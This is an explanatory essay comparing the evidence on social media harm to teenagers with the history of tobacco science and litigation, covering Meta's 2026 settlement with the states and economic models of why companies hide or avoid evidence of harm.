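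Haidt and Rausch's explanation is plausible, but sorting a few dozen studies after seeing their results can easily produce a false pattern. The evidence for withdrawal from social media is also weak, as Wadsley and Ihssen's week-long study suggests. The six-week experiment of 2020, the longest until then, found a smaller benefit than the four-week experiment of 2018. This comparison does not support Haidt and Rausch, though it does not refute them either, because the two experiments took place in different years.

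Their stronger objection is that an experiment that removes one person at a time would miss any benefit of a whole group leaving together, and could even make quitting look harmful. A teenager who is the only one to quit Instagram may miss invitations and jokes, but if the whole class left, its social life might move elsewhere. In Bursztyn's study, students wanted an average of $59 to give up TikTok for a month and $47 to give up Instagram, but would pay to be rid of the apps if most others on their campus left too. Allcott and colleagues also accept that the effects could differ if many people left together.

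However, a preference for leaving together does not show that leaving together would relieve depression. The college rollout is the best test so far of a change across whole groups, and its effect was no larger than the 2018 experiment's. A critic can fairly say that the group-wide effect is still a hypothesis, and that the known effects are too small to explain the historical trend. Even if every young person experienced the 0.111 effect found among young women on Instagram, that would account for less than a third of the 0.37 decline since 2008. Haidt and Rausch can answer that Instagram is one app among several, and that nobody has yet measured the effect of growing up with all of them.

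Other influences on young people are larger. In data from 47 countries, the difference in life satisfaction between students with a strong and a weak sense of belonging at school was six times as large as the difference between light and heavy users of social media, according to the World Happiness Report (2026). These are correlations, and unhappiness may itself make students feel less welcome at school. A government can also restrict social media and improve schools at the same time, though it may find it easier to pass a ban than to improve schools.

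*A collective review on some potential negative impacts* (2025) describes an international group's attempt to find out what researchers agree on. More than 120 researchers assessed 26 claims, drawn mainly from *The Anxious Generation*, over several rounds of surveys, and the organisers redrafted each statement in response to criticism. By the end, 92–97% of respondents rated the main conclusions as accurate or somewhat accurate. They agreed that adolescent mental health has declined in several Western countries and that heavy use of smartphones and social media can cause sleep problems. For girls, they agreed that social media use "may be associated with" body dissatisfaction and a risk of sexual harassment. They judged the evidence for age limits and school phone bans preliminary.

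The percentages are high partly because repeated redrafting tends to produce statements cautious enough for nearly everyone to accept. For example, the claim that a minimum age of 16 would benefit adolescents' mental health became a statement that the evidence is preliminary. Haidt and Rausch helped to draft the claims, and there were signs that critical experts were more likely to drop out. In the opening survey, which is at least as informative, two-thirds of 150 experts said that the overall effect on adolescents' mental health depends on the circumstances, 26% said that it is negative and 4% that it is positive.

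### What "unsettled" meant in 1960 and what it means now

Korteweg (1956), in *The Significance of Selection in Prospective Investigations*, wrote that "it will never be possible to furnish mathematical proof" of the link between smoking and lung cancer. He argued that people should act once there were strong signs that smoking was an important cause and it was highly improbable that something else was the main one. By 1960 the evidence met both conditions. The studies of smokers agreed closely, the risk rose with the number of cigarettes, and Cornfield's argument had ruled out any ordinary hidden cause. The remaining questions were mostly about biology. A tobacco company could still truthfully say that nobody had proved how smoke turns a healthy lung cell into a cancer, but Korteweg's standard did not require that proof.

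Researchers are still uncertain how large social media's effect is, who suffers it and which features cause it. Many researchers in this field have industry ties, but those ties are not needed to explain the disagreement, because experiments by independent academics also produce small average effects. A company that says scientists disagree about whether social media causes teenage depression is describing the current research fairly. It would mislead parents if it used that disagreement to cast doubt on lost sleep or sexual harassment, for which the evidence is much better.

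The answer also depends much more on the standard of proof than it did for cigarettes. After Babel, Haidt's online publication, argues that the right standard depends on who is deciding. Haidt and Rausch ask readers to decide only whether harm is more likely than not, as in a civil trial, because they think that wrongly making children wait until 16 to use social media would do little harm. The first results from Australia's law suggest that it has some drawbacks. A fifth of children said that the law had affected them negatively, often because they found it harder to keep in touch with friends. The share of parents who did not know that their child was using social media rose from 23% to 33%. These drawbacks may be acceptable, but they have to be weighed against a benefit that nobody has yet measured.

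Researchers could get better evidence by asking whole year groups in randomly chosen schools to stop using the same apps for a term, then comparing them with year groups that kept using them. This would test teenagers rather than adults, and groups rather than individuals. To reliably detect an effect of 0.09 standard deviations, an experiment that assigns individuals needs nearly 2,000 people in each group, and one that assigns whole schools needs more because classmates resemble one another. Doll and Hill found a much larger effect with 649 pairs of men.

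## What have courts decided, and does Meta's settlement match the tobacco settlement?

The strength of the scientific evidence has been a poor predictor of who wins in court. Cigarette makers beat almost every lawsuit for forty years, even after the Surgeon General had concluded that smoking causes lung cancer. Meta and Google lost the first social media addiction case to reach a jury, although scientists still disagree about how much social media harms teenagers. A civil jury decides only whether a company more likely than not harmed the person suing. The result also depends on who sues, which law they sue under and which documents they have.

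### How the cigarette companies lost

Smokers and their families filed about 800 suits between 1954 and 1994. By the usual count, juries found for them in only two, and higher courts overturned both verdicts. Jurors tended to blame the smoker. In 1988 a New Jersey jury decided that Rose Cipollone, who had died of lung cancer, was 80% responsible for her illness. The jury still awarded her husband $400,000 because early advertisements had implied that the cigarettes were safe. An appeals court ordered a new trial, and the family dropped the case in 1992. The companies refused to settle and fought every procedural point, so few plaintiffs' lawyers could afford to continue.

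The states got around the argument that smokers had chosen to smoke by suing over their own medical costs. In May 1994 Mississippi's attorney general, Mike Moore, sued to recover what the state had spent on treating poor smokers. The companies could not blame the state for those losses, because the choice to smoke had not been the state's.

Minnesota and the insurer Blue Cross and Blue Shield sued three months later and concentrated on obtaining documents. Their lawyers obtained about 35 million pages and showed the most damaging ones to a jury over several months in 1998. The companies settled for more than $6 billion that May, just before the jury was due to deliberate. They also agreed to keep two document warehouses open to the public, in Minneapolis and in Guildford, England. Mississippi, Florida and Texas had already settled separately.

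### The Master Settlement Agreement

The other 46 states signed the Master Settlement Agreement with the four largest cigarette companies in November 1998. The companies agreed to pay an estimated $206 billion over the first 25 years and to keep making annual payments indefinitely. The payments rise with inflation and fall when people buy fewer cigarettes, so they work much like a tax on each packet. The companies immediately raised their prices by about 45 cents a packet, so smokers paid for most of the settlement.

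The agreement restricted how companies could sell cigarettes but did not require them to change the cigarette itself. It banned billboards, cartoon characters, branded clothing and payments to show cigarettes in films, and it forbade companies to target anyone under 18. It dissolved the Tobacco Institute, the Council for Tobacco Research and the Center for Indoor Air Research, and barred companies from agreeing with one another to suppress health research. Companies also had to keep the documents they had produced in the states' lawsuits on public websites until 2010.

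Some of the money paid for a new foundation, now called the Truth Initiative, which used advertisements to tell teenagers how cigarette companies had manipulated people. Matthew Farrelly and colleagues later estimated that the campaign accounted for about a fifth of the fall in teenage smoking between 1999 and 2002.

Companies that did not sign the tobacco settlement could have charged less than those that did. The settlement therefore let the signers pay the states less if they lost sales to these rivals, but a state could avoid the reduction by requiring the rivals to set aside money for future claims. This gave the states a financial reason to protect the companies they had sued.

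Smoking kept falling after the 1998 tobacco settlement. About 42% of American adults smoked in 1965, 24% in 1998 and 11% in 2023. The share fell by roughly half a percentage point a year both before and after the settlement, but in proportion to the number of remaining smokers, the later fall was nearly twice as fast. Among high school students, smoking fell from 36% in 1997 to under 2% in 2024, though the two figures come from different surveys. Many teenagers took up e-cigarettes instead.

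The tobacco settlement was only partly responsible for the fall in smoking, because states also raised cigarette taxes and banned smoking indoors. Its clearest effect was to raise prices. Economists usually estimate that a 10% rise in price cuts cigarette purchases by about 4%. A packet cost a little over $2 in 1998, so an extra 45 cents should have cut purchases by about 8%.

The states spent little of the tobacco settlement money on preventing smoking. Congress's audit office found that between 2000 and 2005 they put about 30% of it into health care and 23% into budget shortfalls, but less than 4% into tobacco control. Some states sold bonds backed by the future payments, which gave investors a financial interest in people continuing to smoke.

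### The 2006 ruling

The tobacco companies admitted nothing in the 1998 settlement. A court first made full findings about the industry's conduct in the federal government's racketeering case, which Judge Gladys Kessler heard over nine months in 2004 and 2005. In an opinion of more than 1,600 pages, she found that the companies had deceived the public about disease, addiction, "light" cigarettes, second-hand smoke and their marketing to young people.

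The government won almost no money. It had asked for $280 billion of past profits, but an appeal court ruled during the trial that racketeering law allows only remedies that prevent future violations. Kessler instead ordered the companies to publish corrective statements, and they fought over the wording for eleven years. In 2015 the appeal court struck out an introduction stating that the companies had "deliberately deceived the American public", because it was about past conduct. The statements appeared in newspapers and on television in November 2017, and in shops in 2023.

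Kessler also extended the companies' duty to publish documents until 2021. The archive at the University of California, San Francisco, now holds more than 14 million tobacco documents. It has probably stayed useful longer than any other remedy, since researchers can still use it to study questions that nobody had thought of in 1998.

### Why plaintiffs sue over design

Section 230, which Congress passed in 1996, bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what its users post. If a teenager develops an eating disorder after watching diet videos on Instagram, the family generally cannot sue the company for showing them. A lawsuit has a better chance if it concerns something the company did itself.

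The leading example is *Lemmon v. Snap*, from 2021. Snapchat had a filter that let users display their speed, and many users believed the app would reward them for exceeding 100 miles an hour. Three young men died in a crash at well over that speed. Their parents sued Snap for designing a dangerous product, and a federal appeals court let the case go ahead because Snap could have removed the filter without changing anything its users posted.

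A feed is harder to separate from the posts it shows. In November 2023 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who oversees the federal social media cases, went through the injured users' complaints feature by feature. She allowed claims about weak parental controls, poor age checks and filters that alter people's faces. But she held that Section 230 blocked claims that the platforms should have set default time limits, closed at night, given the feed an end or stopped using algorithms to hold attention, because each change would limit what they published. In the parallel California cases, however, Judge Carolyn Kuhl let plaintiffs argue that such features were harmful whatever the posts contained.

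Section 230 does not protect a company's own statements, so it does not block deception claims, such as a claim that a company misled parents about its app's safety. These claims are also the closest legal match to Kessler's ruling because they depend on what the company knew when it spoke.

Some critics think the distinction between design and content is false. They argue that nobody would scroll for hours through dull posts, so a jury that blames the scrolling is in effect blaming the posts. American courts have long been unwilling to hold publishers liable for how their work affects an audience. After a school shooting in Kentucky in 1997, parents sued the makers of video games and a film that the gunman had enjoyed, and a federal appeals court rejected the suit. The critics think the new cases make the same kind of claim but present it as one about design, and that platforms that fear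 such suits will remove lawful posts that might upset someone.

The objection is strong against claims about ranking, because forcing a company to change how it orders posts also changes what people read. It is weaker against claims about late-night notifications or filters that imitate cosmetic surgery, because the company could drop these features without silencing any user. It hardly applies to false statements about safety. Tobacco plaintiffs rarely faced this objection, because cigarettes are not speech.

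### Two verdicts in March 2026

The plaintiff in the Los Angeles trial, whom the court called K.G.M., was 20 and had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine. She said the apps had contributed to her depression and distress about her body. TikTok and Snap settled with her before the trial. Jurors were instructed not to hold the remaining defendants responsible for the content of the posts and videos she had seen.

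On 25 March the jury found that Meta and Google had been negligent in designing their apps and had failed to warn of the danger. It awarded $6 million, half as compensation and half as punishment. Meta's share was $4.2 million (70%) and Google's was $1.8 million (30%). The judge denied a challenge to the verdict, and the case has gone to appeal.

The sum is tiny for either company, but thousands of people have similar claims. If 3,000 of them each won $6 million, the total would be $18 billion. That is unlikely, because lawyers try strong cases first, and the appeal could still undo this verdict. Grady Carter, the first American smoker to collect damages from a cigarette company, won his trial in 1996 but did not receive the money until 2001.

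In a case less about addiction, New Mexico argued that Meta had misled the public about how safe its apps were. State investigators had posed as children on Facebook and Instagram and received sexual messages from adults. On 24 March, a day before the Los Angeles verdict, a jury in Santa Fe found that Meta had broken the state's consumer protection law and set penalties of $375 million. The law allows up to $5,000 per violation, so the jury must have counted at least 75,000 violations.

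The court later added an abatement order, which requires a defendant to help undo a harm to the public. EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, put the August judgment at nearly $1 billion. If the judgment is upheld on appeal, New Mexico will receive more than $450 per resident.

### The states' trial

In October 2023 other states sued Meta together in federal court. They alleged that Meta had designed its apps to hook young people and misled the public about the risks. They also alleged that it had collected data from children under 13 without their parents' consent, which the federal law COPPA forbids.

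In June 2026, Gonzalez Rogers refused Meta's request to resolve the case without a trial. She found real disputes about deception, harmful design, and whether Meta knew that children under 13 were using its apps, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). She also ruled that, if COPPA applied, Meta had not met the law's requirements for parental notice and consent.

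The trial opened in Oakland on 18 August with four states: California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey. They wanted changes to the apps and roughly $200 billion in penalties, as Calvert noted in *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General* (2026). Consumer protection laws produce such sums because fines apply to each violation, usually up to $2,500 in California. If a court counted a million teenage users (an invented figure) as one violation each, the maximum would be $2.5 billion, although a judge could impose far less.

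Meta and the states settled before the jury reached a verdict. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, had begun to testify, and Mark Zuckerberg was due to follow (PBS's *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*). The states accused Mosseri of publicly promoting "Take a Break", a feature that nudges teenagers to close the app, even though very few of them used it (WNYC's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial*). If the accusation is right, the promotion resembles the marketing of light cigarettes.

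On 26 August the parties filed a settlement instead. Gonzalez Rogers said the court had received it at 6 a.m. She asked how teenagers might get around the new controls and what would happen to those whose parents could not or would not supervise them. But the Daily Journal reported that she did not want to prolong the case "for a tweak". She entered the consent judgment the same day, so it is now a court order.

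Every state except Florida and New Mexico has settled, as have the District of Columbia and three territories. Meta denies the allegations and admits no wrongdoing. The settlement ends the states' consumer protection and COPPA claims, but not claims by private individuals, school districts or towns.

### What Meta has to change

PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026) details the terms. The central one limits users under 18 by default to two hours a day across Facebook and Instagram combined. When the time runs out, most of the app stops working until midnight. Meta must also block teenagers' access between midnight and 6 a.m. A teenager can loosen either restriction only with a parent's approval.

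Time spent messaging or watching videos at least 22 minutes long doesn't count towards the two hours. When a teenager reaches the limit, Meta may not suggest switching to either activity. The limit applies to a teenager's combined use of all their accounts, and Meta must use phone numbers, email addresses and device data to find accounts that belong to the same person.

These rules are much stronger than the reminders and optional controls the platforms had tried before, because they apply unless a parent turns them off. But the two-hour limit is generous. According to Kentucky, TikTok's teenage users averaged about 108 minutes a day, so the same limit on an app used that much would affect only the heavier users.

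The settlement also requires Meta to hide the number of likes from teenagers, block filters that imitate cosmetic surgery, and mute most notifications overnight and during school hours. Meta must show warnings after 15 minutes of continuous use, and longer or more prominent ones after 60 and 90 minutes in a day. It must also respond to 90% of teenagers' reports of harmful content within six hours, according to *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026).

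The agreement does much less about the recommender system. Teenagers can choose a feed that shows only accounts they follow, newest first, and can turn autoplay off. Parents can require both. Meta must offer the chronological feed every 90 days unless the teenager stops the reminders. But the ranked feed remains the default, and none of these terms changes the weights that determine what it shows. A teenager who changes no settings will get the same kind of feed as before, for up to two hours.

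These protections depend on Meta knowing which users are teenagers. Within a year, it must check the age of every user in the states that settled. Commercial methods may mistake no more than 3% of users aged 13 to 15 for adults, and no more than 10% of those aged 16 and 17. For methods Meta builds itself, the limits are at first 7% and 14%. With a 10% error rate, 100,000 out of a million 16-year-olds would have adult accounts and none of the protections.

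Meta has until late December 2026 to introduce the warnings and the chronological feed, and about two months more for most of the other changes. Nobody knows yet whether they work. Catherine Sebastian of Wellcome, a British research charity, told the Science Media Centre that "robust independent evaluations" would be needed to show whether such design rules prevent harm. Researchers could learn a lot by comparing teenagers in the states that settled with teenagers in Florida, unless Meta introduces the same limits everywhere.

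Gonzalez Rogers had ruled in 2023 that injured users could not sue over the lack of a default time limit or an overnight block. Meta accepted both in a contract, which Section 230 does not prevent. Similarly, the Supreme Court struck down Massachusetts's limits on outdoor cigarette advertising in 2001 because federal law pre-empted them, but the cigarette companies had already given up their billboards in the tobacco settlement. A state that made Meta's two-hour limit a law could expect a First Amendment challenge.

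### The money, and who else has to pay

New Jersey announced that the settlement guarantees $12.1 billion and could reach $17.1 billion, while Meta put the total at about $18 billion. According to PPC Land, the annual payments in the agreement's exhibits add up to about $16.7 billion, of which $11.66 billion is guaranteed and $5.02 billion depends on what other companies do. Another $459 million, which settles older complaints about how Facebook shared users' data, brings the sums to New Jersey's totals. Meta also pays the states $75 million for their costs. Meta's figure probably also includes a separate agreement with Texas. The state will receive more than $1 billion under that agreement, according to Kerr County Lead's *Federal judge approves Meta settlement sending over $1 billion to Texas*.

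New Jersey's attorney general called Meta's settlement the largest state consumer protection settlement outside the tobacco deals of the 1990s, but it is much smaller than those deals. The cigarette companies promised about $8 billion a year, nearly seven times Meta's guaranteed $1.2 billion, and prices have roughly doubled since then, so the gap is even wider after inflation. *Meta's $17 billion teen safety settlement* (Rossini, 2026) put the penalties Meta might have faced in the hundreds of billions. California's guaranteed payments come to about $39 per resident, less than a tenth of the per-resident amount of New Mexico's judgment.

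New Mexico took a risk that the other states avoided. It could have lost at trial and may still lose on appeal, and it had to pursue the case for years. The other states will also get changes to the apps sooner than they would have after a verdict and a long appeal.

How the payments are calculated matters as well as their size. Cigarette companies pay more when they sell more, and they passed the cost on to smokers, who bought fewer cigarettes. Meta owes a fixed sum however long teenagers spend on Instagram, and its users pay nothing, so the payments themselves give neither Meta nor teenagers a reason to reduce that time.

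Meta will pay the states the last $5 billion only if its rivals accept similar restrictions. Meta's announcement names TikTok and YouTube, but the agreement also includes Snap. All three would have to adopt equivalent time limits, overnight blocks and age checks, whether by agreement, under a law or voluntarily with an independent audit. The condition also requires any of them with annual profits above $10 billion to owe the states at least as much as Meta's conditional payments.

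The same trigger would tighten the limits on Meta's own users to one hour a day on each app and a block from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. Without it, the time limit and overnight block last only five years.

Meta has a fair argument that teenagers who reach a limit on Instagram will open TikTok instead. In the 2020 election experiment, adults who left Instagram spent all the time they saved on other apps. But the condition also gives the states a financial reason to pursue Meta's competitors, much as the tobacco agreement did with companies that hadn't signed. The states had more to lose in the tobacco case because they could forfeit money they were already due.

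Gonzalez Rogers doubted that the payments would ever become due, because the other companies are not parties to the case. The lawyers replied that several states are already suing those companies or considering laws that would impose similar rules. TikTok has settled with Alabama, but that deal would help meet the condition there only if its restrictions are equivalent to Meta's.

The states may also misspend the Meta money, as they did the tobacco money. The permitted uses include crisis lines, after-school programmes, phone-free school zones and grants to school districts. Some states must spend at least half on these remedies, others can spend the money on any lawful purpose, and a few have not finalised their terms, according to the University of Georgia's *Will Meta's mega-settlement change social media?*. A legislature short of money will find it easy to treat a payment every January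 as ordinary income.

### The two settlements side by side

| | Tobacco, 1998 | Meta, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Money | About $206 billion over 25 years, then more with no end date; varies with cigarette sales | $12.1 billion over ten years, or up to $17.1 billion if rivals follow; fixed |
| Admission | None | None |
| Product changes | None to the cigarette; permanent limits on marketing | Time limit, overnight block, hidden likes and other defaults for teenagers; ranked feed stays the default |
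| Research | Closed three industry bodies, banned agreements to suppress health research, paid for a foundation | Meta has announced a research foundation, but the general terms do not provide for one |
| Documents | Companies had to publish what they had produced in the states' suits | No general release of internal documents |
| Oversight | States enforce it in court; an auditor calculates the payments | States enforce it in court; an auditor tests compliance every year for five years |

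Meta's settlement goes further than the tobacco settlement in changing the product. Cigarette companies could keep selling the same cigarette to adults, and cigarette design stayed largely unregulated until Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration authority over tobacco in 2009. Meta has to change how its apps work, and the auditor will test whether it has. Compliance is also harder to check, because anyone can see whether a cigarette billboard is still up, but only Meta's data can show whether its software recognises a teenager's second account.

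The auditor's full reports will be confidential. The states will see them, and the auditor can take concerns directly to the attorneys general, but parents and outside scientists will have to trust a public summary. Meta is also under an order not to make misleading statements about its safety features, which is useful only if someone with access to the data can tell when a statement is misleading.

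### Documents and research

The settlements differ most in whether they make company documents public. Minnesota treated the tobacco companies' documents as part of what it had won, and the Master Settlement Agreement required every company that signed to publish its own. Meta's agreement has no comparable requirement in its terms on payment, auditing and enforcement. According to PPC Land, under the agreement's product rules, data on how well the limits and age checks work goes to the auditor rather than the public.

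James Steyer, head of the campaign group Common Sense Media, called the deal "social media's Big Tobacco moment" and credited the "devastating evidence that was emerging in the trial" (Common Sense Media's *Statement on Meta's Multibillion-Dollar Settlement* (2026)). But the deal also stopped more of that evidence from emerging, because it ended the trial in its second week, before Zuckerberg had testified. The trial was due to last through October, according to Bansal and Hendrix's *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (2026). Papers that courts have already unsealed, including some about Meta's research, remain public, but anyone who wants to read the full Project Mercury file still has to wait for another case.

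Meta said the agreement would establish an independent research foundation and that the company would share data with it from users who consent. Sharing this data could be valuable, since outside scientists have struggled to get it. But unless the agreement includes terms on the foundation's budget, its board or the data it can demand, a state would find it hard to enforce the promise. Users who consent may also differ from those who refuse.

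Lawyers' control of research has come up in the Meta cases as it did in the tobacco ones. In October 2025, District of Columbia judge Yvonne Williams ruled that Meta could not use attorney-client privilege to withhold certain messages, because its lawyers appeared to have advised staff to block or remove research findings to limit the company's liability. Meta replied that these were routine legal discussions and that nobody had deleted any findings. The ruling relied on the same exception for fraud that opened the tobacco files in Minnesota, though it covered far fewer documents. Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms* reports that at the settlement hearing, Gonzalez Rogers also raised concerns about how Meta was handling privilege.

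The remaining lawsuits could still bring out more documents. Hundreds of school districts are suing the platforms for the cost of dealing with students' mental health. The first of those cases, from Kentucky, was due for trial in June 2026, but YouTube, Snap and TikTok settled, and Meta followed on 21 May, as Reuters' *Meta settles first US case over school costs* (2026) reported. Such settlements pay the plaintiff, but the public gets only the documents that courts had already released. For decades, tobacco companies preferred to win smokers' suits at trial rather than settle, but those suits also produced few documents until Minnesota insisted on them.

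### Europe's preliminary findings

The European Commission is pursuing similar complaints without a jury or an injured plaintiff. Under the Digital Services Act, it must show that a large platform failed to assess and reduce the risks it creates, which is easier than proving that an app made a particular teenager ill. In February 2026 it preliminarily found that TikTok's addictive design broke the law. On 29 April it issued preliminary findings that Instagram and Facebook had failed to keep out children under 13. On 10 July it issued further preliminary findings on addictive design, listing infinite scroll, autoplay and push notifications among the features at fault, PPC Land reports.

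The Commission has not yet ruled on these accusations. A company can read the Commission's evidence and reply to it, or offer binding changes, before the Commission decides whether to impose a fine. The Commission's approach could still go further than Meta's American settlement, because the Commission can object to infinite scroll itself, while the settlement allows teenagers two hours of it a day. The Commission can also demand a company's internal documents and data on its algorithms, but it doesn't have to publish them.

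## When does it pay a company to hide or avoid evidence of harm?

The cigarette companies signed the Master Settlement Agreement 44 years after the Frank Statement, and Meta settled with the states six years after it stopped Project Mercury. A penalty that comes so late can be smaller than the profits a company earned by waiting, even if it looks enormous.

### A simple model

Economists often treat corporate wrongdoing as a gamble. In the simplest version, hiding evidence of harm pays when

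profit kept by delay > penalty × chance of getting caught ÷ (1 + r)^years

The profit kept by delay is the extra money a company makes by carrying on unchanged instead of publishing the evidence and fixing the product. The penalty includes fines, damages and lost business. The chance of getting caught is the managers' own estimate when they decide. The last term accounts for the time before the company pays the penalty, where r is the yearly return it can earn on its money in the meantime. At 8%, a company that invests $215 million today will have $1 billion in twenty years.

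Suppose that hiding a study protects $150 million of profit and that the penalty would be $1 billion. The table gives the expected cost of that penalty today, in millions of dollars, at 8%:

| Chance of getting caught | Penalty due at once | Due in 10 years | Due in 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 232 | 107 |
| 20% | 200 | 93 | 43 |
| 10% | 100 | 46 | 21 |

Hiding the study loses money only where the figure is above 150. A company with a 50% chance of getting caught still gains from hiding the study if it can delay paying for twenty years.

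In *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?*, Shapira and Zingales (2026) apply a model of this kind to the chemical company DuPont, using its internal documents. By 1984 DuPont knew that PFOA, a toxic chemical it used to make Teflon, had entered drinking water near one of its factories. An incinerator would have cut the emissions for a total of about $19 million in 1984 dollars. Executives decided against it and doubled production.

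DuPont eventually paid just over $1.1 billion, most of it in 2005 and 2017. Discounted at 9.8% a year, those payments were worth about $100 million in 1984. Doing without the incinerator therefore made financial sense if executives put the chance of getting caught below 19%. If DuPont had paid ten years earlier, the threshold would have been 7.4%. By a cautious estimate, the harm to local people's health came to $369 million, almost twenty times the cost of the incinerator.

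Shapira and Zingales argue that DuPont's executives must have thought the chance of getting caught was below 19%, because the company was caught only through four unlikely events, including a set of careless emails and a new legal doctrine in West Virginia. Four independent events that each have a 50% chance all happen only 6% of the time. But DuPont might also have been exposed in some other way, which the 6% doesn't include. Their evidence from regulation is better. In 1991 the Environmental Protection Agency briefly reduced the penalties for reporting chemical risks late, and companies sent in 11,000 reports, four times as many as in the previous fifteen years. Companies had evidently been withholding a lot of information. Still, DuPont is a single case, and Shapira and Zingales do not claim to know how common such decisions are.

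### What the settlements cost

Galloway (2026), in *Little Tobacco Moment*, calls Meta's settlement with the states a speeding ticket. The guaranteed payments of about $1.2 billion a year are 0.6% of Meta's 2025 revenue, which The Korea Times' *Meta reaches $17 bil. settlement with states in landmark trial over teen* gives as $201 billion.

Whether a penalty deters a company, however, depends on how much the company profits from the conduct, not on its total revenue. A fine of 0.6% of revenue would deter conduct that earned the company 0.3%. Nobody outside Meta knows how much profit delay protected, but we can use the model to calculate how much would have made delay worthwhile. If Meta had foreseen in 2020 that it would pay $1.2 billion a year for ten years from 2027, those payments would have been worth about $5.1 billion at the time, at a discount rate of 8%. Six years of delay would then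 have been profitable if safer apps would have cut Meta's profits by more than $1.1 billion a year. If Meta thought it had only an even chance of having to pay, the threshold would have been $550 million a year.

Amanda Raffoul and colleagues estimated in 2023 that Instagram earned about $4 billion a year from American users aged 13 to 17. If a safer design had lost Meta a little over a quarter of that sum, it would have cost more than the settlement. Such a loss is possible but far from certain, and Meta also faces New Mexico's judgment, its payment to Texas and thousands of private claims. The calculation does not show that anyone at Meta reasoned this way.

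Cigarette companies passed most of their penalty on to smokers. Each could safely raise its prices because its main rivals faced the same charge on every packet. Meta has no similar way to pass on a penalty because auctions set the price of its advertisements, so its shareholders probably bear more of each dollar of a penalty than tobacco shareholders did.

Meta's shares rose about 1% on the day of the settlement because the deal removed the risk of a trial in which the states might seek $1.4 trillion, according to *Meta's stock rose after an $18bn settlement* (The News International, 2026). The Korea Times reports that this figure came from Meta's own court filing and that legal experts thought such a penalty unlikely, if not impossible. *Meta's $17.1 billion settlement will be over 12-times larger than the second* (Hong, 2026) puts the maximum settlement payment at 1.17% of Meta's market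 value.

Galloway argues that the settlement paid for itself because the company's shares rose 1% in one day, adding $14 billion to a company worth $1.4 trillion. But shares often move by 1% for unrelated reasons, and the price already reflected the penalty investors expected. The rise suggests only that the deal was better than they had feared.

The Master Settlement Agreement did little lasting damage to the tobacco companies' owners. Frank Sloan and colleagues found that between 1999 and 2002, after the settlement, tobacco shares earned more than shares in other companies, and profits from American cigarette sales rose.

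### Would larger penalties deter?

A larger penalty may not deter a company from hiding evidence, because the company partly controls its chance of getting caught. If that chance were fixed, a large enough penalty would always work. At ten times the $1 billion, for example, hiding the study loses money everywhere in the table. But if a company responds to a tripled penalty by hiding evidence so well that its chance of getting caught falls by two-thirds, the expected cost stays the same. DuPont's staff called PFOA the company's "number one legal issue", and one of its lawyers ran workshops on what not to write down. Shapira and Zingales conclude that heavier penalties can make concealment worse.

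They would rather shorten the delay, for example by charging compound interest on damages from the date of the harm. American courts usually award simple interest, if any, so a company that prolongs a lawsuit in effect borrows at a low rate from the people it injured.

Broader evidence on whether penalties deter corporate crime is mixed. In 2016, Natalie Schell-Busey and colleagues pooled 58 studies of corporate crime and found that deterrence was most consistent where governments combined several measures, such as inspections and penalties. Few of the offences studied resembled the suppression of research.

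### The incentive not to know

A company can also avoid finding out whether its product is harmful. *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (Wagner, 1997) explains why American law rewards this. To win a lawsuit, someone who develops cancer decades after using a product has to show scientifically that the product can cause cancer. The manufacturer is best placed to do that research, but any danger it finds becomes evidence for lawsuits against it. If it does no research, probably nobody else will, and the victim has no case. Some courts protect a company that did every test the science of the day allowed, but others do not, so a company cannot rely on careful testing to protect it.

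A company that hasn't studied a danger can also face a smaller penalty, because plaintiffs seeking punitive damages typically have to show that it knew of the danger and disregarded it. Such a company also has no report that could leak. In 1991 DuPont's scientists asked for money to study PFOA further, and executives decided to "do the study after we are sued".

Wagner reports that more than 80% of chemicals in commerce had no toxicity research. This fits the theory but does not prove it, because some companies may have skipped tests simply to save money.

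Not knowing about harm only partly protects a social media company. Outside scientists can pay people to leave Instagram and measure how they feel, but they cannot easily switch off autoplay for a million randomly chosen users. If the platform never runs such a test, plaintiffs have evidence about the app as a whole but little about the feature they are suing over. Jason Sattizahn says Meta managers thought some survey answers were "too risky" to know, which fits this incentive, but Meta disputes his account.

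### The problem of acting alone

Suppose two rival platforms use autoplay, and each faces $15 million in expected damages if it keeps the feature. Dropping autoplay would cost a platform $10 million because people would watch less, and another $10 million if its rival kept autoplay, because some users would switch. A platform that dropped it alone would lose $20 million to save $15 million, so neither does. If both dropped it, each would lose only $10 million to save $15 million, so both could sincerely want a rule that requires them to drop it.

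This is a respectable reason for the clause that makes about $5 billion of Meta's payment depend on its competitors. Galloway gives a more cynical one, that Meta has turned its rivals into shields. Both reasons may apply.

Cigarette makers had to stay silent together, because if one had admitted that its cigarettes caused cancer, nobody would have believed the others' denials. Their joint campaign of 1954 helped to keep them united. In 1968 Helmut Wakeham of Philip Morris wrote that some rivals were expanding biological research in their own laboratories despite a "gentleman's agreement" in the industry. An agreement not to look for harm protects every member, but it is fragile because each company wants to know what the others might discover.

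There is little evidence that a safer platform would lose users to its rivals. Adults who left Instagram in the 2020 experiment spent the time on other apps, but they had given up Instagram altogether rather than switching to a safer version. In the Northwestern field experiment, people whose feed contained fewer toxic posts enjoyed the platform as much as before. Managers may be overestimating what they would lose by making a platform safer.

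### Who gains inside the company

The model treats a company as one person who collects the profit and later pays the penalty. In practice, the managers who collect the profit have often left before the penalty arrives. In 1984, DuPont's bonus fund depended on the company's earnings. By 2003, when the press began covering PFOA, 19 of the 29 directors from 1984 had died or retired. Shapira and Zingales searched the coverage and found that it named almost none of the executives responsible.

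The evidence for social media is anecdotal. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, testified in Oakland that the company put profit before safety and focused on how often and how long people used its products. His testimony alone cannot establish how Meta set pay and promotions. A better test would compare the bonuses of teams that increased use with those of teams that reduced harm, but those records are not public.

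### Would punishment end internal research?

Meta has done more research on its users' well-being than its rivals are known to have done, and it has supplied plaintiffs with the most damaging quotations. Other companies could reasonably conclude that they should do less research.

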